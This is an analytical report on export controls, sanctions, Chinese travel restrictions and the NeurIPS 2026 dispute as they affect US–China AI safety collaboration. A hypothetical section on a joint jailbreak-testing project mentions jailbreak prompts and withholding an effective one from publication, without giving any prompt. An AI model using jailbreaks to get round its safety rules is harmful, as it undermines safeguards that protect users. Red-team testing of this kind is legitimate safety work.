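Chen Lan, the invented Berkeley doctoral student from Wuhan, is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. Her supervisor therefore needs a licence to show her any source code that would need one for export to China. The rule would no longer apply to her if she got a green card. If she became a British citizen instead, BIS would treat the disclosure as an export to Britain, because it goes by her most recent citizenship or permanent residence, not her birthplace. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* adds that the regulations do not prohibit or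 regulate the hiring of foreign nationals.

The rule has little effect on someone like Chen in most AI research. Typical machine-learning code isn't on the list of specially controlled items, so it can generally be shared with an ordinary Chinese citizen without a licence. Visitors who still work for a listed organisation are treated differently. In an old answer that is still available, BIS concluded that telling something to an employee on sabbatical from a listed Indian organisation amounts to telling the employer. Students at a listed university, however, don't count as part of the university.

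Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reports that nine universities told BIS they might have broken the deemed-export rules. The cases most often involved electronics, telecommunications and information systems, or aerospace. Nine voluntary reports can't show how common violations are, and the categories don't separate AI safety from other computing.

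### Chips, rented computing and model weights

American export law requires a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, including Hong Kong, or to any company headquartered there, wherever the chips will be located. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200.

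Until recently, Chinese customers could rent computing power on chips abroad. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing such capacity was not subject to the EAR and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, limits this access. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing to organisations headquartered in China. The rule also extends chip licensing to Singapore and four other countries.

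Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Testing an existing model usually takes a handful of chips, while training a leading one takes many thousands, so the rule is aimed at more computing than most safety experiments need. A cloud company with many Chinese customers could still turn away a small research group, because it may be unclear how to add up the computing, a point on which Morrison Foerster advises firms to comment.

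Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

Open weights could always be shared freely because they are published. The position of closed weights is less clear. They no longer have their own control category, but if they count as software or "technology" (the rules' term for know-how), they are still subject to the EAR, and a laboratory would need a licence to send them to an institute whose Entity List entry covers all such items. The abolished category treated weights as technology, which suggests that BIS might do so again.

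### Which Chinese safety organisations are on the Entity List

Four organisations with some role in AI safety are on the list:

- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)** joined in March 2025. The Federal Register notice says that it acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and that it had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".
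- **Zhipu AI**, a model developer that grew out of Tsinghua, joined in January 2025. The Federal Register (2025) names several companies in its group. BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) gives the reason as advancing military modernisation through AI research. In 2024 Zhipu had signed the safety commitments that leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit.
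- **Beihang University**, in Beijing, which has researchers working on attacks against AI models, has been on the list since 2001 because of its work on rockets and drones.
- **Harbin Institute of Technology**, whose researchers co-wrote a widely cited survey of false statements by language models, joined in 2020. BIS accused it of seeking American technology for Chinese missile programmes.

BIS gave military reasons for all four entries. The academy objected that the decision had no factual basis, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the academy argued that its research is publicly accessible and that it has taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. Zhipu said it had always followed the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's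 Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

These replies don't answer the accusation, since an institute can publish openly, care about safety and still do defence work. But the academy's notice doesn't identify the models, chips or customers involved, so outsiders can't check the accusation.

Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance were not themselves on the Entity List at the end of 2025. American partners were therefore free under this law to work with most of the best-known Chinese safety groups, though BIS can add names to the list at any time.

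### An invented project: a joint jailbreak test

Suppose a Berkeley group and a listed institute in Beijing want to test language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The institute's entry covers everything subject to the EAR. Berkeley is paying with a private donation, so the federal grant bans don't apply. The partners probably need no licence if they use open-weight models, bring in nothing confidential and publish everything, but each departure from that plan adds legal risk.

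**Shared code.** The group can freely share anything already in a public repository. Code that it writes for the project and intends to release probably qualifies as fundamental research. A private testing tool that Berkeley borrowed from a company does not, and sending it to Beijing would need a licence. Older, unreleased Berkeley code is harder to classify because it wasn't written for the project. The group can avoid the problem by publishing that code first and sending its partners the link.

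**Unpublished results.** Berkeley can send drafts, scores and datasets to its co-authors without a licence if it intends to publish them. If the group finds a jailbreak so effective that it decides never to publish it, Berkeley may need a licence to share the prompt, although a lawyer could argue that a prompt isn't "technology", which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use something.

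It is also uncertain whether the exclusion applies during a temporary embargo, such as the few months security researchers often give a company to fix a flaw before they publish it. The EAR expressly allow a short delay to protect patent rights but don't mention this kind of delay. The exclusion would apply again once the embargo ended.

**Model access.** Both teams can download an open-weight model. Wiley explains that BIS has historically not treated foreigners' use of hosted software as an export if they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled know-how. By that reasoning, the institute could send prompts to a closed American model without an export licence. It is less clear whether the API key a program uses to query a model counts as a "licence key".

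The developer's terms may be stricter than the law. Anthropic, for example, refuses to serve Chinese-owned businesses, and Berkeley could break its contract by lending the institute its account. Berkeley could be more cautious by running the prompts itself and sharing the answers it plans to publish.

**Computing time.** Sending the institute even one advanced chip would require a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. Letting its researchers remotely use a few chips in Berkeley appears to be lawful, because the November rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and these chips stay in California. The project is also far below the threshold. But the EAR bar Americans from supporting certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence work. Since BIS listed the institute for defence work, Berkeley would need to know what its partners were running on the chips.

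A doctoral student at a listed university who gets a visa may come to Berkeley and work on the open parts of the project. Berkeley must check her background more carefully and apply the ordinary deemed-export rule for Chinese citizens. If she is on the institute's payroll, BIS is likely to treat what she learns as going to the institute, so she needs a licence to see the company's private testing tool. Many young researchers in China study at a university and work part-time at an institute, and the FAQs don't cover this combination.

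The partners may publish together and list both affiliations. A shared byline isn't an export under export law, and once the paper is public, anyone may send it to the institute.

The partners could rely on another exclusion if they wanted to turn their test into a technical standard. BIS exempts ordinary software and know-how that people release while developing a standard they intend to publish. In an earlier rule, BIS acknowledged that it was unclear whether companies needed a licence when listed organisations sat on the same standards bodies. The exclusion could suit safety tests well, because developers in both countries would need to know exactly how a shared test works.

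### Caution beyond the law

Some losses of access follow directly from the rules. After BIS listed Harbin Institute of Technology, the American company MathWorks stopped providing the university with MATLAB, software that engineers use for calculations and simulations. MathWorks would have needed a licence to continue.

Other restrictions go further than the law requires. When BIS added the telecoms company Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE, a large engineering society based in New York, barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

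Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory run by the University of California, has a more lasting policy. Its *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* refers to a "general practice of declining" visits, guest lectures, research funding and other activities with listed organisations. Even when lawyers find nothing unlawful, managers have to approve an exception. They may ask for a speaker's passport, academic transcripts and history of military ties. The guidance also suggests considering what the laboratory would lose by not engaging.

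A government laboratory has more secrets to protect than most computer science departments, so its policy may not be typical. Harvard also checks events for export problems. Its *FAQs for Program and Event Screening* (2025) warns staff that teaching or demonstrating restricted material to foreign nationals can count as an export. That advice is ordinary compliance because it concerns restricted material, but refusing a lecture based entirely on published papers would go beyond what the law requires.

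Universities have an incentive to refuse joint projects, because permitting an unlawful export can bring penalties and bad publicity, while the loss of a paper from a lawful project draws little notice outside. Legal review also takes time that a small safety group may not have. Nobody has counted how many joint AI safety projects universities have refused or researchers have dropped for this reason, so the examples show that over-caution exists but not how much research it prevents.

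### Beijing's countermeasures

China has responded with lists of its own. In April 2025 its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. It later suspended the ban, and extended the suspension by two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Exporters must still apply for a licence for each sale. The American suspension of the 50% rule ends on 10 January 2027 and the Chinese suspension ends at about the same time, so the two governments could reinstate both measures at once.

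The Chinese measure restricts what Chinese exporters may sell, and none of the major Western AI laboratories is among the 16. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 could matter more for researchers. It forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations, and it lets the injured party sue in a Chinese court. An American university with a campus in China could therefore face a lawsuit there for refusing a partner that American law requires it to avoid.

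## Rules and press reports: how China limits its researchers' contacts

American rules mostly restrict what researchers may share and which partners public money may support. China has similar rules, but it also restricts who may leave the country. A regulation from July 2026 lets officials stop people who have broken technology rules from going abroad. Press reports describe broader limits, under which some AI experts need permission for every foreign trip. The regulation is public, but these reports rely mostly on anonymous sources.

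### Who can be stopped from leaving

China's cabinet, the State Council, published Order 841 on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Most of its 19 articles cover matters such as visa fraud, travel agents and the safety of tourists. Article 4 gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Three older laws grant similar powers.

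| Law | Who can be stopped | Who decides | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 841 | People detained for border fraud or illegal crossings | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty |
| Order 841 | People whose unlawful acts abroad endangered national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after their return |
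| Order 841 | People who broke export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No fixed term |
| Exit and entry law of 2012 | People who may endanger national security and interests | A State Council department | No fixed term |
| Counter-espionage law, revised in 2023 | People who might harm national security or seriously damage national interests once abroad | The state security ministry | A period that the ministry sets |
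| State secrets law, revised in 2024 | People with access to state secrets who lack approval to travel | The authorities responsible for approving the trip | While they have access and for a period afterwards |

The third ground in Order 841 is the most relevant to AI researchers. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say it requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, so officials cannot stop someone just because of their job or employer. An unnamed professor at a Chinese police university interpreted it the same way in the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) and added that the provision does not target academic exchanges. The immigration agency told the newspaper that the regulation would not affect normal tourism, study or business travel.

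This reading fits the text of Order 841. But the laws of 2012 and 2023 already let officials stop people for what they might do, even if they have broken no rule, so a researcher with a clean record can't rely only on the assurances about Order 841.

Officials must normally tell the person in writing why they cannot leave and how to challenge the decision. According to Xinhua's text of the order, officials can skip this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases nearly always involve security, so officials could probably use the exception often, and a researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

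Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security vaguely and change the definition easily. He said outsiders would learn how China uses its new powers only from actual cases.

The order also affects ordinary conference travel. Border officials may ask travellers for documents and electronic data that support the stated reason for a trip. Whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy, and an organisation that issues a false letter faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $7,000. Honest conference organisers have little to fear from the fine, but researchers may not want to show unpublished results to a border official.

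### Secrets, data and foreign money

China's other security laws affect what researchers can share from within China. The revised state secrets law covers secrets in science and technology, and requires institutions to protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could still cause harm if leaked. A professor who does only open research normally has no access to state secrets and doesn't need travel approval under this law, but a colleague with a defence contract may need it even to attend an unrelated AI safety workshop.

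The 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law widened the definition of espionage to include illegally obtaining or providing "documents, data, materials or items" that concern national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. The definition also covers people who do this with funding from a foreign organisation. The law doesn't specify which research data concerns national security. Suppose a Chinese group with a foreign grant finds that several Chinese models help users attack power grids. Publishing the general finding would probably carry little risk, but sending the funder an unpublished list of the models' weaknesses would be much harder to defend.

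The data-export rules are clearer. Since March 2024, Chinese institutions have been able to export data from academic cooperation without a security assessment, provided it contains no personal information or "important data". Important data is data that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. An institution does not have to treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have published a notice classifying the data that way.

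In the hypothetical jailbreak test, the Beijing team could therefore normally send Berkeley its prompts and scores. Conversation logs from real users would be harder to send. Logs from fewer than 100,000 people a year can be exempt from the main export procedures if they contain nothing sensitive, but people tell chatbots about their health and money, and that information counts as sensitive.

China's export controls can cover models and code. Like the American deemed-export rule, China's 2020 export control law covers giving a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation. A separate catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques since 2020, such as certain voice and recommendation systems. The rules on technology exports also apply to transfers through technical cooperation. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or a conversation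 could count as a transfer. They recommend particular care with AI research staff and with employees who plan to join joint research projects after leaving the company.

Under a 2017 law on overseas non-profit organisations, a foreign charity that wants to fund work in China must register an office there or find a Chinese partner and file for a temporary activity. Chinese organisations may not otherwise accept its money for activities in China. Exchanges between universities or scientific institutes are exempt and follow separate rules, so Oxford can work with Peking University more easily than a Californian foundation can fund a small safety group in Beijing. The restrictions probably help explain why China has so few independent safety organisations.

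### What the press has reported about AI experts

In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people, reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might have one detained as a bargaining chip, as they believed had happened to the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested in 2018. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. The pressure was strong, but Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* later noted that it was not an outright ban.

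Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Chinese government agencies had begun telling some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before travelling abroad. Previously, some engineers at private firms had only had to report their trips. The agencies chose people partly by their perceived importance to the country, so a junior researcher with rare skills could need approval when a senior manager did not.

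Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and didn't say how many people the restrictions covered. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Ghosh (2026) wrote the same day in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Some retellings went further than Bloomberg's report. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* credits Bloomberg but adds that top researchers at private companies were being asked to hand over their passports. Bloomberg's article mentions employers holding passports only in connection with state-owned firms and Communist Party officials. The technology news site The Information separately reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, but The Next Web's article doesn't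 confirm that the practice has spread.

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the restrictions now applied to some families. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. Bloomberg said this was not a blanket travel ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the relatives of everyone on the list. The Ukrainian site InternetUA wrote that two people had told Bloomberg that agencies had already informed several experts about the family rule. Sources also expected the list to grow.

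The immigration agency's assurances two weeks earlier were about Order 841, so they don't show whether these reports are accurate. The approval system seems to have a legal basis other than the order. Bloomberg described the system two months before China published the order, and Song and Guan find no general approval requirement in the order. Article 4 doesn't mention relatives either. The law does require approval for people with access to state secrets, who may include some of the experts, but nobody quoted in the reports explained the legal basis.

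An employer's refusal is also legally different from an exit ban, though the difference matters little to a researcher whose employer is holding their passport. Song and Guan note that someone who travels without their organisation's approval normally breaks an internal rule, while border officers need a formal decision from a competent authority to enforce an exit ban.

The reports are consistent and come from two respected news organisations, so it is likely that some leading AI experts need permission to travel. Many other outlets repeated the story, but most relied on Bloomberg and added no evidence. It is unclear from the reports whether the system covers dozens of people or thousands.

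### The Manus case

Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The Chinese commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and foreign investment. During the investigation, the authorities barred two of the co-founders from leaving China, the *Financial Times* reported. In April China blocked the purchase and ordered Meta to undo it, according to the Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026).

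The case raised a problem that China's older technology rules had not clearly solved. A start-up's most valuable knowledge is often in its founders' heads, and they can take it abroad without shipping anything. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, wrote in August 2026 that Article 4 now gives a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive. The authorities could already have imposed such bans under the 2012 law, but the new article explicitly ties them to technology rules. Chinese officials' published explanation of the order gave the illegal transfer of technology abroad as one reason for it.

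The Manus case probably didn't start the restrictions on AI experts. The warnings about travel to the United States came almost a year before Meta's purchase, and Bloomberg's sources said the new approval system was not necessarily linked to the case. Officials more likely responded to the case by tightening an existing policy and paying more attention to private companies.

Writing a joint safety paper is very different from selling a company, since the researchers usually publish what they know. The Manus case matters more for safety researchers who want to move abroad. A Chinese researcher who takes a team to a Western laboratory, or starts a safety company in Singapore with Western investors, could now face some of the same questions as Manus's founders.

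### Which limits reach safety researchers

Bloomberg's sources mentioned founders, researchers and executives in advanced AI, but its May report identified no one as a safety researcher. The approval system could still apply to safety staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, because people who test a leading model before its release often know how the company built it.

Most Chinese safety researchers work at universities and state institutes, where travel controls are older. Bloomberg notes that China has restricted the travel of prominent university researchers for years. Staff at public universities generally need their institution's approval for work trips, and some must also hand in their personal passports. In October 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that local authorities were collecting passports from more schoolteachers and other public employees. Practice varies between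 institutions, so Tsinghua's practice can't reliably be inferred from that of a provincial school.

Chinese policy has also made some academic trips easier. Under 2016 guidance, institutions are to manage research trips separately from officials' trips, which are strictly limited in number and length. A professor going to a safety conference therefore shouldn't have to compete with administrators on study tours for a limited number of trips.

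DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. He rarely appears in public, so his refusal alone doesn't prove that officials stopped him. The newspaper also reported that the founder of another leading Chinese AI company had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing.

Other Chinese experts did go to Paris that month. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who works on AI policy at Tsinghua, appeared on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, and CnAISDA launched at an event during the summit. In November 2025 Tsinghua co-hosted the forum in Melbourne. These examples show that academics and policy experts could still travel when officials were already warning company founders about trips to America. They are weaker evidence about late 2026 because they predate the approval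 system that Bloomberg described.

Researchers can also decline invitations without anyone formally stopping them. A professor who has to ask a cautious university office for permission may decide that a three-day workshop isn't worth the trouble. The state can discourage contact in other ways, as CAST did when it acted against the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

The travel restrictions may also affect where young researchers choose to live. Bloomberg points out that ambitious engineers may feel they have to choose early between staying in China and going abroad. Some of those already in the West may hesitate to return if succeeding in China could mean that they, and perhaps their families, lose the freedom to travel. The career data don't yet show whether this is happening.

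Meanwhile, China has made it easier for foreigners to visit. *China expands cross border policies to boost exchange of talents* (2025), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis that was updated in February 2026, counts 50 countries whose citizens can enter without a visa. Britain and Canada joined that month, under a waiver that allows stays of up to 30 days and is due to run until 31 December 2026. The United States was not among the 50. An Oxford researcher could therefore fly to Beijing for a week of meetings without a visa, while a Berkeley colleague would normally need one.

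In October 2025, China introduced the K visa for longer stays, which lets young foreign science and technology graduates come without an invitation from a Chinese employer. Government programmes also offer foreign and returning scientists research money and well-paid posts. Under American rules on foreign talent programmes, an American safety researcher who accepts a part-time professorship in Beijing might lose federal funding for a laboratory at home.

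## Conference records: Chinese participation and the 2026 NeurIPS dispute

Conferences are a common reason for Chinese AI researchers to travel abroad. In machine learning they are also where people publish, so a researcher who can't take part misses the chance to publish there as well as the trip.

### Why a few conferences matter so much

Machine-learning researchers send their best results to annual conferences rather than journals, above all NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Volunteers review the papers, and employers treat an acceptance as a sign of quality. In China this is partly formalized. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the national society for computer scientists, sorts conferences into classes, and universities link those classes directly to promotions and performance reviews,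 as the technology news site 雷峰网 explains in *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS's 2025 fact sheet reports that it accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, about a quarter. The selection involved 21,921 reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, senior volunteers who each oversee the review of a batch of papers. About 24,500 people attended the main site in San Diego. Companies recruit at the conference, and KrASIA describes a University of Toronto student who works on AI in biology visiting the booth of the Chinese company ByteDance.

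AI safety researchers use the same conferences, but publication records are a poor guide to who does safety research. Anthropic, one of the main Western safety laboratories, came last in a ranking of companies by their papers at ICML 2026.

### Chinese shares of papers and authors

The career trackers found that researchers working in China rose from 11% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 to 41% in 2025. China also overtook the United States in papers at NeurIPS 2025, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis by the mapping tool AI World that The Wire China cites.

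*ICML 2026全景报告* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 网易, presents an analysis by a research group called MTRI, which had eight AI agents read the titles and abstracts of all 6,341 papers accepted to ICML 2026. MTRI assigned each paper to the country of its first author, who has usually done most of the work. China led the count for the first time at an ICML, and the seven highest-ranked institutions were all Chinese universities.

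The evidence for ICLR 2026 is weaker. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, a machine-written summary of a news report, attributes over half of accepted papers to mainland China and Hong Kong combined.

| Conference | What the figure counts | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Authors, by current workplace | 41% | 34% |
| ICML 2026 | Accepted papers, by first author | 39% | 26% |
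| ICML 2026 | Spotlight papers, by first author | 29% | 32% |
| ICLR 2026 | Accepted papers, including Hong Kong | Over 50% | Not given |

The rows are not directly comparable. MTRI also found that 84.4% of the ICML papers with a Chinese institution had a Chinese first author. This implies that about 2,900 papers, or 46% of the total, had at least one Chinese institution. If the ICLR figure also counts every paper with a Chinese institution, the two conferences are closer than they appear in the table.

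Spotlights are papers the organisers consider especially good. American first authors had 172 and Chinese first authors had 154, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But Chinese first authors had many more papers overall, so 6.3% of their papers were spotlights, compared with 10.3% for American first authors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The NeurIPS fact sheet doesn't break down reviewers or attendees by country. If 41% of the 2025 reviewers worked in China, the same share as among authors, a complete Chinese boycott would have removed about 9,000 reviewers. The real number is unknown, but the organisers clearly had a lot to lose in March 2026. All of these figures cover machine learning as a whole, with no separate count for safety.

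### Five days in March

On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation, the American non-profit that runs the conference, released the handbook for its December meeting in Sydney. The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing institutions under US sanctions, and linked to a government tool for checking names. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions.

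CCF responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or do academic work for the conference. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, according to *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, the AFP report in The Star. The next day CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

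Some researchers, not all of them at Chinese institutions, protested individually. An AI-generated digest published with Caixin's article names two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, who declined senior roles at the conference, and Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who refused to review for the first time since 2020. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, also refused to review, despite having no link to a listed institution or a sanctioned country.

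In its *Statement* (2026) of 27 March, CAST announced that it was no longer taking applications to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026 and was redirecting the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also said it would no longer accept the conference's 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects.

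The second measure covers only projects that CAST funds, and CAST isn't China's main funder of basic research. A Tsinghua professor could still list a NeurIPS paper in a grant application to another body. Several news reports made the measure sound broader. AFP, for example, wrote that CAST would no longer recognise the papers, but CAST wrote that it still recognised their academic influence if Chinese scholarly societies had evaluated them fairly. Younger researchers may have paid more attention to the political signal than to the exact wording.

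The organisers apologised the same day and limited the rule to the Treasury's SDN list. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and wrote that it had never meant to restrict participation beyond what the law required.

### Which list the organisers had linked to

It matters which list the organisers first used because only some of the possible lists include organisations that do AI safety research. In its apology, NeurIPS mentions only a "US government sanctions tool" that was broader than necessary. The Transmitter identifies it as the search tool of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions. WIRED, in *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, describes a database that also included the Commerce Department's Entity List and a list of organisations with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Yicai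 Global (2026) calls it the "entity list", while Tang, writing for the same outlet on the same day, names the SDN list.

The Transmitter's version is the most likely. OFAC's tool searches the SDN list and several weaker Treasury lists, one of which stops Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies with alleged military links. The tool labels each result "SDN" or "Non-SDN". NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, uses the same labels. The organisers refuse submissions from SDNs and their affiliates but will consider those from "Non-SDN" institutions.

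OFAC's tool doesn't cover the Entity List, but many well-known companies, including Huawei, are on both that list and the Treasury's investment list, which may explain WIRED's description. WIRED could still be right if the link went to the Commerce Department's combined search page, which does include the Entity List. The difference would have been large:

| Institution | First rule, if the link went to OFAC's tool | First rule, if WIRED is right | Corrected rule |
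| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, Megvii | Barred | Barred | Accepted |
| Tencent | Accepted | Barred | Accepted |
| Beijing Academy of AI, Zhipu, Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology | Accepted | Barred | Accepted |
| Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The third row lists the four organisations on the Entity List that have some role in AI safety. Under the more likely reading, the organisers never excluded them. The centres of Chinese safety research in the last row were not excluded under either reading. But nobody could be sure at the time which reading was right, and an author at Beihang who saw the word "sanctioned" in the handbook had good reason to worry.

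Caixin's AI-generated digest wrongly places Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii on the SDN list. These companies were at the centre of the dispute, and the corrected rule would still exclude them if they were on the list.

The SDN list includes about 873 Chinese entities, according to Tang. The corrected rule also covers anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes" to be affiliated with a listed entity, but it does not define affiliation. Authors must list all their affiliations on OpenReview, even a consulting job that takes up 20% of their time, so the organisers could notice a part-time post at a blocked company. NeurIPS had just apologised for linking to the wrong list, yet its revised handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) refers authors to "U.S. State Department Guidelines", even though OFAC is part of the Treasury.

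### What happened afterwards

The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its position after the apology, and there is no public sign of a change since. National scientific bodies, including CAST, had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make those conferences more competitive.

Authors had until May to decide whether to submit. A researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that the decision was difficult because collaborators came from different regions, institutions and companies, each with different constraints. The dispute probably did most damage to ties with the West through these mixed teams, because a joint paper can go to only one conference at a time, and one author who fears the consequences at home can keep the whole team away. A Chinese scientist who had previously served as an area chair said that many colleagues had decided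 not to submit because they feared it would seem "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Both accounts are anonymous and date from before the deadline, so they describe intentions rather than what people finally did.

As of early December, there is no public breakdown by country of the 2026 submissions or accepted papers. The meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, so Chinese attendance is also unknown.

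Figures from other conferences don't show the boycott's effect. PulseAugur suggests that the strong Chinese showing at ICLR in April means tensions haven't put people off, but authors submitted those papers the previous autumn, months before the dispute. ICML's January deadline also came before the dispute, so its record Chinese share isn't evidence about the boycott either.

IJCAI, an older general AI conference that met in Bremen in August, is a slightly better comparison. CCF had downgraded it from class A to class B, which should have made it less attractive to Chinese authors, but they still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. 雷峰网 concluded that people may overestimate the influence of CCF's rankings. But IJCAI takes submissions early in the year, when some authors may not have known about the downgrade or may have already written their papers for the conference.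 The result makes it plausible, but does not show, that CAST's narrower measures had only a small effect on NeurIPS.

Some Chinese researchers stayed involved in NeurIPS. Yisen Wang of Peking University is one of the 2026 tutorial chairs, and someone from Ant Group helps run the evaluations and datasets track. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the organising committee, publicly criticised the episode but kept helping the conference. "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others," Wu wrote on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu.

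Tie-Yan Liu, the founding dean of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, is due to give an invited talk at NeurIPS 2026 in Sydney on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that no one working at a mainland university or research institute had given an individual invited talk at the main venue before. Tang Jie of Tsinghua took part in an invited panel in 2023, and Zhou Lidong spoke in 2024 as head of Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Liu also worked at Microsoft Research, for over twenty years.

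Mengye Ren of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that there were "very few, if any" collaborations between China and the United States and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. WIRED counted 141 joint papers at that conference, so the claim about collaborations is too strong. The worry about giving talks is harder to check, but it is consistent with other cases in which American universities have gone beyond the written rules.

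### ACM, IEEE and the law on editing

NeurIPS defended its corrected rule as consistent with the policies of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and IEEE, both American organizations that must follow the same sanctions law. A rule limited to the SDN list is evidently compatible with a large Chinese presence. Scott Delman of ACM told The Wire China that 40% of ACM's roughly 40,000 articles in 2025 had a corresponding author in China, twice the share in 2020.

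IEEE's short-lived ban on Huawei reviewers in 2019 is the closest precedent. AFP credits strong opposition from Chinese academics for its reversal, but the Commerce Department's clarification also played a part, so it is hard to say how much the protest achieved. Huawei's researchers could still submit papers to IEEE, so its ban was narrower than that of NeurIPS, which refused papers. The NeurIPS organisers reversed course without any public ruling from Washington.

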